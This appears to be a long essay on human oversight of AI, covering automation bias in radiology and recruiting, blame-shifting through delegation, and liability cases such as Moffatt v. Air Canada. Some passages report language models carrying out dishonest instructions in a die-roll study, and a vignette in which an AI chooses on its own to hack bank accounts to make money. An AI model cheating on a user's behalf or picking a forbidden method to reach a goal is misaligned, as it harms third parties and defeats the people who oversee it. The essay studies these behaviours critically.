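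For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) hired 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five senior radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but showing them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. They also took about 4% longer with the estimates.

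The radiologists did move towards the AI's estimates. This helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent but did harm when the AI was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the evidence.

The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. If a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 50%, and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by nine, she should raise her estimate to 90%. In the model that best fitted the data, the AI's evidence had about a quarter of its proper weight, which would raise her estimate to only about 64%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which uses the same data, also finds that people underweight the AI.

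The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both were based largely on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist takes into account a faint shadow on a lung, and the AI then reports a 40% chance of disease because of the same shadow. She has learned little from the report, but if she treats it as a second piece of evidence, she counts the shadow twice. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it tended to raise their own estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

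The participants lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. This counts against fear of lawsuits as an explanation, because a radiologist who worries about missing a disease might never lower an estimate.

Doctors have also failed to use help that language models could have given them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a trial in which some doctors could use a language model and others only their usual reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions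 a later trial in which GPT-4 did modestly improve doctors' performance, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors have training in AI.

### Less effort with a better machine

The arithmetic at the start assumed that the reviewer's skill stays the same when the machine improves. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that skill may fall, because a reviewer with a good machine has less reason to make an effort. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from records of real people who had taken an international numeracy test, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had a tool that was right about 85% of the time, others had one that was right about 75% of the time, and they knew which kind they had.

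Recruiters with the better tool made less accurate decisions than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the tool's recommendation automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference, because they were good at improving on the worse tool's advice.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking takes effort, so people check only when the tool leaves enough doubt. If a recruiter thinks it worth checking whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%, she will look closely at an applicant when the tool's confidence is 80%, and skip the check when it is 95%. A better tool has high confidence more often, so she checks fewer applications and misses errors she would otherwise have caught.

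Invented numbers show how this can make the final decisions worse. If a tool errs 25% of the time, and an alert recruiter corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrides 5% of its correct results, about 16% of the final decisions are wrong. If a better tool errs 15% of the time, but a complacent recruiter corrects only a tenth of its errors and still overrides 5% of its correct results, about 18% are wrong. Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may do better with the weaker tool. In this example, though, the firm would do better still to use the stronger tool without a reviewer, because only 15% of decisions would then be wrong. The weaker tool makes sense only if the firm needs an attentive person for another reason, such as catching applicants who have learned to trick the software.

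In February 2026 Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton business school, named an extreme form of this behaviour "cognitive surrender". The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* defines it as when a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". Adopting the judgement as one's own distinguishes surrender from ordinary reliance. A doctor who accepts a score because she has no time to check it may still know that the judgement is the tool's, whereas a doctor who has surrendered thinks of it as her own and so sees no reason to check it.

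Accepting a machine's answer without checking it is sometimes reasonable. Nobody repeats a calculator's long division by hand, and a recruiter with a perfect tool would be wise to follow it every time. Accepting the answer is an error when the person has good reason to doubt it or could easily see that it is wrong. The same column describes a Volvo test in which almost 30% of people let a partly self-driving car run into an object on the road.

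It is hard to tell whether growing agreement with a machine is a good sign. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists at an American hospital system that introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. Patient deaths stayed about the same, which is reassuring but inconclusive, because deaths are a crude measure of missed or wrongly diagnosed clots.

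Repeat scans give only weak evidence of whether radiologists were right to overrule the tool. Some radiologists diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged. When these patients were scanned again within 30 days, neither the radiologist nor the tool found a clot in 54% of the repeat scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved a real clot. Some radiologists also rejected half of the tool's alarms, while others rejected almost none. They are unlikely all to have been right, so a hospital cannot tell how good its oversight is from its average rate of agreement alone.

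### When people do catch errors

People review a machine's work best when they have information that it lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists became more accurate when they could see the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. Radiologists working without the AI outperformed it when its predictions were uncertain. The emergency doctor who learns that her patient takes blood thinners has a similar advantage.

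In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, people did slightly better than the model on a set of 60 questions about whether someone in a conversation had a hidden agenda. People were right 83.3% of the time and the model 81.7%, a difference of only one answer. People noticed attempts to manipulate someone, while the model was better at spotting technical threats, which suggests that they could usefully check each other.

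Even the doctors in Pakistan rejected much of the wrong advice. Those given the altered recommendations named the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the first group was still right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Some of these doctors never looked at the advice, so this figure doesn't only measure how well people catch errors, but it is still higher than the 30% in the table at the start.

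### Remedies

One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested such designs, such as hiding the AI's suggestion until the person had made a decision or asked for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often than when they saw suggestions with explanations from the start, but they did not like these designs.

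The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Overall accuracy rose, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common. The delay may have weakened any benefit of answering alone first, since the experts could hardly have remembered their first answers. But in one part of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists always gave an assessment before they saw the AI's, and Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnoses.

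Explanations have not helped much either. Across their 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explaining the AI's answer nor showing its confidence significantly changed how well people and AI did together. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases, but helped much less when the models' answers were biased, and that adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore the benefit.

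A model can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so an explanation helps only if checking it is easier than solving the problem from scratch. For example, a person can easily check an answer if the tool points to the sentence in a long document that supports it. Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. People also tended to focus on the first answer and neglect the second, even when the second was correct.

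One recent confidence display did work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues of 72 doctors trained in AI. As before, the doctors diagnosed six invented patients, this time with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three cases. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

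The light was based on ratings from three language models of different families, so it gave the doctors a second opinion as well as a measure of confidence. It may work less well outside the trial, because the researchers had written the errors into the advice on purpose, and another model could probably recognise many of them. Other models are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, as Elliot Kim and colleagues found when they compared hundreds of models. All three might then approve the mistake, and a green light would make the doctor even less likely to check.

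### Sending each case to a person or a machine

Reviewers who combine evidence badly might do better with fewer cases and no AI help. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide up chest X-rays, given how the radiologists in their study behaved. In that division, the AI decides the cases it is sure about, a radiologist decides most of the others without seeing the AI's estimate, and very few go to a radiologist with AI help. Even if missing a disease counts as extremely harmful, radiologists would be involved in only about half of the cases. If they could learn to combine the evidence correctly, the best division would have them work with the AI far more often.

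Dividing the work in advance is a promising idea that researchers have rarely tested. Only 3 of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed did so, and their average gain of 0.22 had a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to be informative. Xu and colleagues split individual questions into parts and had people answer only those where the model's confidence was lowest. Accuracy on questions about long texts rose by 25 points, but people got no better at detecting deception. For that task, the model had split the conversations by subject, such as gardening advice, and none of its questions covered whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

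Routing by confidence also has a serious weakness, which is that nobody sees the machine's high-confidence mistakes, because only low-confidence cases go to a person. The man with the cochlear implant would probably have been one of these mistakes, because the program had learned to ignore the streaks on his scan, so they would not have lowered its confidence. A hospital could reduce the danger by also sending a doctor a random sample of the high-confidence cases and every case in which the patient has a metal implant.

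### Planting errors

Another remedy is to plant known errors among the real ones. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to keep screeners alert. If the software is wrong on 1% of scans, adding four planted errors to every 100 scans would mean a doctor sees about five times as many errors, which would give her more reason to keep looking. The software would have to reveal each planted error as soon as she responded, so that nobody acted on it.

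Seeing errors makes people more cautious, but perhaps not by much. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, of which it failed on one, three or five. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five, so five times as many failures lowered it by less than a quarter. Someone who trusts the machine less across the board will also override more of its correct results, so general caution is not quite the aim.

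Planted errors are perhaps more valuable as a measurement. Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on local cases, because a software update can change its performance without anyone noticing. Such tests measure *e*, planted errors would measure *c*, and following up patients whose doctors overrode the tool would help estimate *f*. If doctors caught 30 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between about 20% and 40%. For a tool that errs 1% of the time, with all errors counted equally, review would then reduce errors only if doctors wrongly overrode fewer than 2 to 4 of every 1,000 correct results, depending on their true catch rate.

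## How delegating changes care, honesty and blame

A hospital can plant errors to measure how many of a machine's mistakes its doctors catch. How hard the doctors try depends partly on what would happen to them if they missed one. Economists would treat delegation as a choice with advantages and disadvantages for the person who delegates. Using a machine can make a mistake less likely while also reducing the consequences for the person who makes it.

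### A recommendation as a shield

Suppose again that missing a bleed is 1,000 times as bad for the patient as the trouble of a second look. Without a tool, the same ratio holds for our emergency doctor, because a miss would bring remorse, a complaint and an inquiry. She therefore takes a second look exactly when her patient would want one. If a tool recommends discharge, she can tell the inquiry that she followed it, and a miss is only 100 times as bad for her as a second look. If the tool recommends a second look and she refuses, she will have to explain why she ignored a warning, and a miss is 5,000 times as bad for her. In the table, we assume that the trouble of a second look is always 1 for her.

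| What the tool recommends | Cost to the doctor of a missed bleed | She looks again if the chance of a bleed is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Discharge | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| A second look | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

Now suppose the tool recommends discharge for a patient whose chance of a bleed is 1 in 200, and the doctor knows this. The patient's expected loss from going home is 1,000 ÷ 200, or 5, five times the loss from a second look. The doctor's expected loss is only 0.5, so she sends him home. She has not misjudged the risk or trusted the tool too much, and a more accurate estimate would not change her decision.

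Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess developed a formal model of this in 2022. In their model, a recommendation changes people's preferences as well as their beliefs, because it sets a default and attaches a penalty to departing from it. Economists usually assume that advice changes only beliefs. The penalty could come from an employer who audits departures, or from people feeling losses more keenly when they measure them against a reference point. McLaughlin and Spiess showed that such a person responds too strongly to recommendations. They suggested that an algorithm could sometimes improve decisions by withholding its recommendation, which in our example would put the doctor back in the first row of the table. She would also lose the tool's information, so this makes most sense where her own judgement is good.

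The economist Alex Albright found evidence of the effect among bail judges in Kentucky. A risk score and a recommendation usually arrive together, so it is hard to tell which one a judge is reacting to. But Kentucky's judges received recommendations in only some cases, so Albright could estimate the recommendation's separate effect. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 40%. Albright argues that judges fear for their reputations if someone they release commits a violent crime, and that a recommendation helps protect them from blame.

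The result fits that explanation but does not prove it, because judges may also follow a recommendation to avoid the effort of finding reasons to depart from it, or because they think the legislature wants them to. The effect may also fade. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky's use of risk assessment changed how judges set bail, but that they drifted back towards their old habits over the next few years.

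A shield from blame can also improve decisions. Suppose a crime by a released defendant is 10 times as bad as jailing someone needlessly. Judges should then release anyone whose risk of committing one is below 10%. But newspapers report crimes by people on bail far more often than needless jailing, so a judge may treat such a crime as 50 times as bad and release only people whose risk is below 2%. If a recommendation to release cuts the blame to a fifth, the judge's threshold returns to 10%. The shield helps here because the judge faced too much blame to begin with. The doctor already faced the right amount, so her shield did harm.

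### Hiring someone else to be selfish

People delegated to each other to avoid blame long before they had software. In 2010 John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber reported experiments in which some people repeatedly decided how much money to share with another person, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got much less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. People could hire the agents who kept the most for their clients without telling anyone to be mean, and agents who wanted work had a reason to share less.

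In 2012, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether delegating also protects people from punishment. In their game, the first of four players could give everyone 5, or choose an unfair split that gave 9 each to himself and a second player and 1 each to the other two. He could also let the second player choose between these options. One of the other two players could then pay to punish anyone by reducing their earnings. After an unfair split, people mainly punished whoever had made the final choice. A player could therefore shift much of the blame by delegating, and Bartling and Fischbacher found that this was a powerful motive to delegate.

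Blaming the second player seems reasonable when he could have chosen the fair split, but people also blame him when he could not. In a version that Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman reported in 2013, he could choose only between two unfair splits. The first player made a fair result impossible by delegating, yet people punished him less than if he had picked an unfair split himself. They punished the powerless second player more, much as the public may blame an operator in a moral crumple zone. They did not punish the second player more when he could only set off a random draw, so an intermediary seems to attract blame by appearing to choose, even when he has no fair option.

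### Telling a machine to make money

A human agent can refuse a dishonest request, and making the request may embarrass the person who wants to cheat. In 2025 Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published 13 studies in *Nature*, with more than 8,000 participants, on what happens when the agent is a machine. In the basic task, participants watched die rolls and reported the numbers. The researchers paid more for higher numbers, so participants could earn more by lying.

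Some participants reported their own rolls. Others had a program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. The share of participants who were honest differed greatly between these groups.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each number | 95% |
| A program that follows rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | 75% |
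| A program that learns from examples | Chose the examples for it to learn from | 50% |
| A program that pursues a goal | Chose a setting between accuracy and profit | 12% to 16% |

People cheated more when they gave the program a goal than when they had to spell out the lie in rules. A rule for cheating had to say something like "if the die shows two, report six". With a goal, a participant only had to ask for more profit and could avoid dwelling on how the program would get it. The pattern also held when participants could choose whether to delegate.

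The stakes were small, and some participants may have taken a setting labelled "profit" as permission to use it. The conditions also differed in ways other than how vague the instructions were. Even so, the fall from 95% to about 15% is too large to dismiss, and users of many real systems set goals rather than rules.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language to either a human agent or a language model. People did not consistently ask models to cheat more often than they asked humans. But human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions about 25% to 40% of the time, while language models did so from about 60% to well over 90% of the time, depending on the model. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people ask their agent to cheat. If a third of human agents comply, 10 will cheat. If 90% of models comply, 27 will cheat, even though the same number of people asked.

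Safeguards reduced the cheating but usually did not eliminate it. A message that explicitly forbade cheating on the specific task worked best, while general appeals to ethics did less. Companies have since replaced the models, and newer ones may refuse more often. But a model that refuses to lie about a die roll may still not treat a request for "better numbers" in a sales report as a request to cheat.

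### What overseers feel responsible for

So far, the person who delegates has wanted the machine to take the blame. Employers, by contrast, often appoint overseers partly so that somebody is responsible. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether overseers still feel responsible when software limits what they can do. In the experiment, 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. It always left the correct action available, except in the last round, when every action led to a crash.

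People with only one action felt less responsible than the others. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. The effect on how people rated the AI is less clear. In their results, Faas and colleagues report a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions, but they say in their summary that these ratings did not change. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly.

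This result is more troubling because nobody could have prevented the crash in the last round, so the people with six options had no more control over it than those with one. If they were thinking mainly of that crash when they rated their responsibility, how responsible they felt depended on the number of options they had rather than on any power to prevent harm. They may also have been thinking of earlier rounds, in which their choices did matter. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices, which leave the overseer feeling responsible without giving her a useful alternative. Participants always had the further option of rejecting every action, but they used it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

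The software also made people more accurate when it restricted them to one action, which left them nothing to decide, but not when it let them choose among two or four. An employer may therefore be unable to get both the best results and a person who feels responsible from the same arrangement.

### Why studies of blame disagree

Whether delegating to a machine protects someone from blame also depends on how other people assign it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that a person can be given more responsibility when working with an AI than with another person. In the first of its four studies, 302 people imagined that they had assessed bank loans with a partner and that the team's decisions had turned out to be discriminatory. They were not told which partner was at fault. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their own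 responsibility at 48 on average with an AI partner and 41 with a human one.

The gap was larger in the other three studies, between 9 and 14 points. It appeared for a minor filing error as well as for irresponsible lending. People who judged someone else gave that person 64 points with an AI partner and 55 with a human one. People who judged themselves were more lenient, but the AI partner still raised their rating from 45 to 56.

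Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is autonomy: people regard an AI as working within limits set by others, so they see its human partner as the one who decides. Ratings of how free each partner was to choose fit this explanation, but a statistical link between two sets of ratings is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the AI's freedom. The researchers did not register their analysis plans in advance, and all four studies used fictional scenarios about the same kind of job.

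*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes the evidence on whom people blame as mixed, though earlier studies often found that they blame the machine. In some studies of self-driving vehicles, participants blamed the system more than the human. In healthcare, they blamed people and machines about equally. In a farming study, they blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision.

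Carro and Lagnado then ran experiments that help explain the conflict. They told about 160 people a story in which an AI system stole money from bank accounts, and varied how much of the plan came from its user. The table shows average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Who chose the goal and the method | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
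| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack bank accounts | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

People blamed whichever party had chosen the method. If the AI had chosen it, whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, people consistently saw the human as more of a cause than an AI in the same role. They seem to expect more of a person than of a machine for the same act, but still to blame a machine heavily if it appears to have made the decision.

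So the results from the loan studies and the table's second row can both be true. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person who works with an AI to one who works with another person, while Carro and Lagnado compared a person with the AI in the same story. Someone could give a machine 70 points and its human partner 50, but have given that partner only 40 for working with a colleague instead. The stories also differ in whether people know who made the mistake. When nobody knows, people may judge by who was supposed to be in charge, but they don't need to guess when they know that the machine chose to break into bank accounts.

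How much people blame the user also depends on who else they can blame. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, people saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, while their view of the AI hardly changed. A study that leaves out the developer may therefore overstate how much blame users would get in real life. The human's role also differs between studies, since a passenger in a self-driving car may have little to do, whereas a loan officer has a job to perform.

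These findings also show that people who delegate can benefit from giving vague instructions. A user who left out the method got 37 points less blame than one who specified it, and Köbis's participants cheated most when they could leave it out. The lower blame may be fair in the bank story, because most people who ask a program to make money do not expect it to commit a crime. But it is less fair when the user can guess what the program will do.

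### Calling a machine an employee

Some companies now list AI agents on their organisation charts as if they were staff. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an experiment by the consulting firm BCG and academic researchers that tested the effect of presenting AI this way. Managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained planted errors. All received the same documents, but the researchers told some managers that an AI tool had written them, others that a human colleague called Alex had, and the rest that an AI team member called Alex-3 had.

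The differences across all 813 reliable responses were not statistically significant, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. But among managers whose companies already had AI "employees", those who thought they were checking Alex-3's work caught 16% fewer errors than those who thought they were checking a tool's. They also asked more often for someone else to review the documents. Gaetano's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* quotes the researchers' finding that these managers assigned about 9 percentage points less accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI. The magazine Success gives an example from an interview, in which a manager responded to an error by an agent called Kevin by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

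This is weaker evidence than the random assignment suggests. About 23% of the managers surveyed worked at companies with AI on the organization chart, so if the share was similar among the reliable responses, each of the three groups had only about 60 such managers. Companies also chose whether to adopt AI employees, and those that did may already have had different managers. Because the result appears only in this subgroup, it needs a second experiment to confirm it.

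The finding about managers is compatible with the loan studies because the studies made different comparisons. The managers assigned themselves less responsibility for an AI employee's work than for a tool's, while people in the loan studies assigned themselves more with an AI partner than with a human one. Both results would follow if people feel most responsible when working with a tool, somewhat less with an AI colleague, and least with a human colleague. If so, a company that calls its software an employee leads people to see it more as a colleague they can blame.

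### Disagreement among managers

Business leaders disagree about who should answer for an AI's mistake. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a survey of more than 1,000 of them by researchers at the Wharton School. About a quarter said the employee who used the AI should answer for a serious error. Another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. About 10% blamed the supplier, and about 10% were unsure.

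The survey appears to be the one behind Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), which Wharton produced with the market research firm GBK Collective. It covered 1,416 leaders and employees at American companies, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). Of these respondents, 67% worked at companies that used AI agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17% worked at companies that let agents act autonomously. Most of these disagreements are therefore about systems that somebody is still supposed to supervise.

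Some of the variation may come from companies having clear but different rules. But if colleagues disagree as much as the whole sample does, two managers at the same company would name the same party only about one time in five. Entrepreneur describes a retailer where an employee used AI to automate emails, and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. The employee wrote the instructions, a manager presumably allowed their use, and a risk team could have required a test on ten customers first. If each assumed that checking was someone else's job, then even before the error the company had the gap in active responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe.

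### Which kinds of blame make people careful

Blame makes a self-interested person take a precaution only if the precaution would reduce their expected blame by enough to justify the effort or expense. So it matters a great deal whether the person who expects the blame can reduce the risk.

The hospital's program missed a bleed in a man with a cochlear implant, and he died. Suppose that his death brings 1,000 units of blame, and that the supplier could have reduced the chance of such a death from 50% to 10% by spending the equivalent of 200 units on tests with metal implants. If the supplier expects all the blame, testing reduces its expected blame by 400 units, so it tests. If it expects the inquiry to put 70% of the blame on the doctor who signed the form, testing reduces its expected blame by only 120 units, so it doesn't test. The doctor has no time to open the scans, so he can do little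 about the risk however much blame he expects. If the supplier were one of 40 people sharing the blame equally, testing would reduce its expected blame by only 10 units.

Blame does not have to add up to a fixed total, although it does in this example. An inquiry could hold both the supplier and the hospital fully to blame if both were careless. But people may not judge blame this way, since they saw the user as less of a cause when a developer was added to the bank story.

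There is some direct evidence that accountability reduces automation bias. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who had run the simulated cockpit experiment, reported another in which they held some participants accountable. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. So accountability can help when people have reliable gauges and time to check them. It would probably help Faas's overseers, who had a single button, much less.

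Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy, hasn't made its own views known, and asks how they reached the decision rather than only how it turned out. If people already know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it.

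A hospital could apply this to the doctor in the first example by asking her what evidence she looked at, both when she follows the tool and when she departs from it. She would then lose 1,000 again if she discharged a patient without a second look and missed a bleed, whatever the tool recommended, so she would take a second look at the patient with a 1 in 200 chance of a bleed. Many organisations instead demand written reasons only from people who override the machine. This discourages careless overrides, but it also gives people who carelessly agree with the machine more protection from blame.

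Blame for people who give machines goals should depend on what they could have expected the machine to do. If a sales director tells an agent to raise revenue and never asks how it did so, the director should get no less blame than one who specified a dishonest method, provided the dishonesty was easy to foresee. Making directors write out every method would remove much of the benefit of having an agent. Asking them to list forbidden methods takes less work and resembles the prohibitions that worked best in Köbis's experiments.

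People who fear blame may hide their mistakes, so more blame is not always better. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 through a confidential reporting system run by NASA. The regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation, unless it was a crime. A hospital could make a similar promise to doctors who admit signing forms without looking at the scans, and might then learn of the problem before a patient dies.

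## How the law divides liability for delegated errors

Under some kinds of liability, a court can order a hospital to pay without finding that anyone there behaved badly. In the case of the man whose bleed the program missed because his cochlear implant left streaks on the scan, his widow's chances of winning damages depend largely on which kind of liability she can rely on.

### Four grounds for making someone pay

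Negligence is the most familiar basis for liability. As Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise American law, the widow would have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm closely enough connected to the breach. If the hospital and the supplier both took reasonable care, her negligence claim fails.

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, however good the cage was. The law generally reserves this rule for unusually dangerous activities.

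Under product liability, a maker pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, often even if it was careful. In a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against such injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Nguyen and colleagues think this reasoning applies to most AI companies too. The widow would still have to show a defect, and a program that misses fewer bleeds than doctors is not obviously defective.

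An employer must usually pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work. Some legal scholars would apply the same rule to software, even though it is not an employee. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies could then no longer reduce their liability by replacing staff with machines. To decide whether a program had been "negligent", a court could ask whether a competent person doing the same job would have made the mistake. The widow would win on that test, because any doctor who opened the scan would have seen the bleed.

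### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In the 1960s the legal scholar Guido Calabresi began to argue that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to place liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply.

Suppose 40 hospitals use the same scan-reading program, and bleeds hidden by metal streaks cause $1 million of harm a year across them. The developer, the hospitals and the doctors who use the program could each do something to reduce that harm. All the figures are invented.

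| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests the program on scans with metal and retrains it | $100,000 | $800,000 | $700,000 |
| Hospitals | Have a doctor read the scan of every patient with an implant | $400,000 | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| Doctors | Open every scan the program clears | $3,000,000 | $950,000 | −$2,050,000 |

The developer is the cheapest avoider, although its precaution prevents the least harm. After the developer takes that precaution, only $200,000 of harm remains, so the hospitals no longer have reason to spend $400,000.

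If the law makes the developer liable, the developer will spend $100,000 to avoid paying $800,000. If the hospitals are liable instead, each will spend $10,000 to avoid $22,500 of the $25,000 it faces in damages each year, and together they will spend four times what the developer would have. If the doctors are liable, they will pay the $1 million or insure against it, because checking every scan costs three times as much, and patients will be no safer.

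In principle the hospitals could pay the developer to run the tests, whoever was liable. But 40 hospitals would have to find out about the problem and agree on how to share the bill.

Splitting liability, like splitting blame, can weaken the incentive to prevent errors. A developer that expects to pay only 10% of the damages would not spend $100,000 to prevent $800,000 in damages, because it would save only $80,000.

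American judges have used a similar comparison to define negligence since a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. By that standard, a developer who skips the test is negligent, but a doctor who does not open every scan is not. If the developer runs the test, negligence law leaves the remaining $200,000 of harm with the patients, whereas strict liability would make the developer pay for it.

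Courts rarely know these figures, which weakens the test. They see one injured person but have to estimate what a precaution would have cost across thousands of others.

### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The reply also linked to a page where the airline said it did not give refunds after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

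In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a customer. This meant that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over what it told the customer, who reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from an agent or representative, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, 650.88 for the flights and the rest for interest and fees.

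The result fits Calabresi's test, because the airline could correct its chatbot once, while customers would otherwise each have to check every answer. But the case was easy, since nobody had to work out how the chatbot came to be wrong and the airline offered little evidence in its own defence. As Business Law Today notes, the decision did not come from a court, so other judges need not follow it.

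### A driver and a carmaker

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

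Tesla told Fortune (2025) that a distracted driver had caused the crash and that it "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology". Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial in which this defence had worked. The jury cleared the company over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. In Benavides's case, however, the victims had not been in the car and had never chosen to rely on Autopilot.

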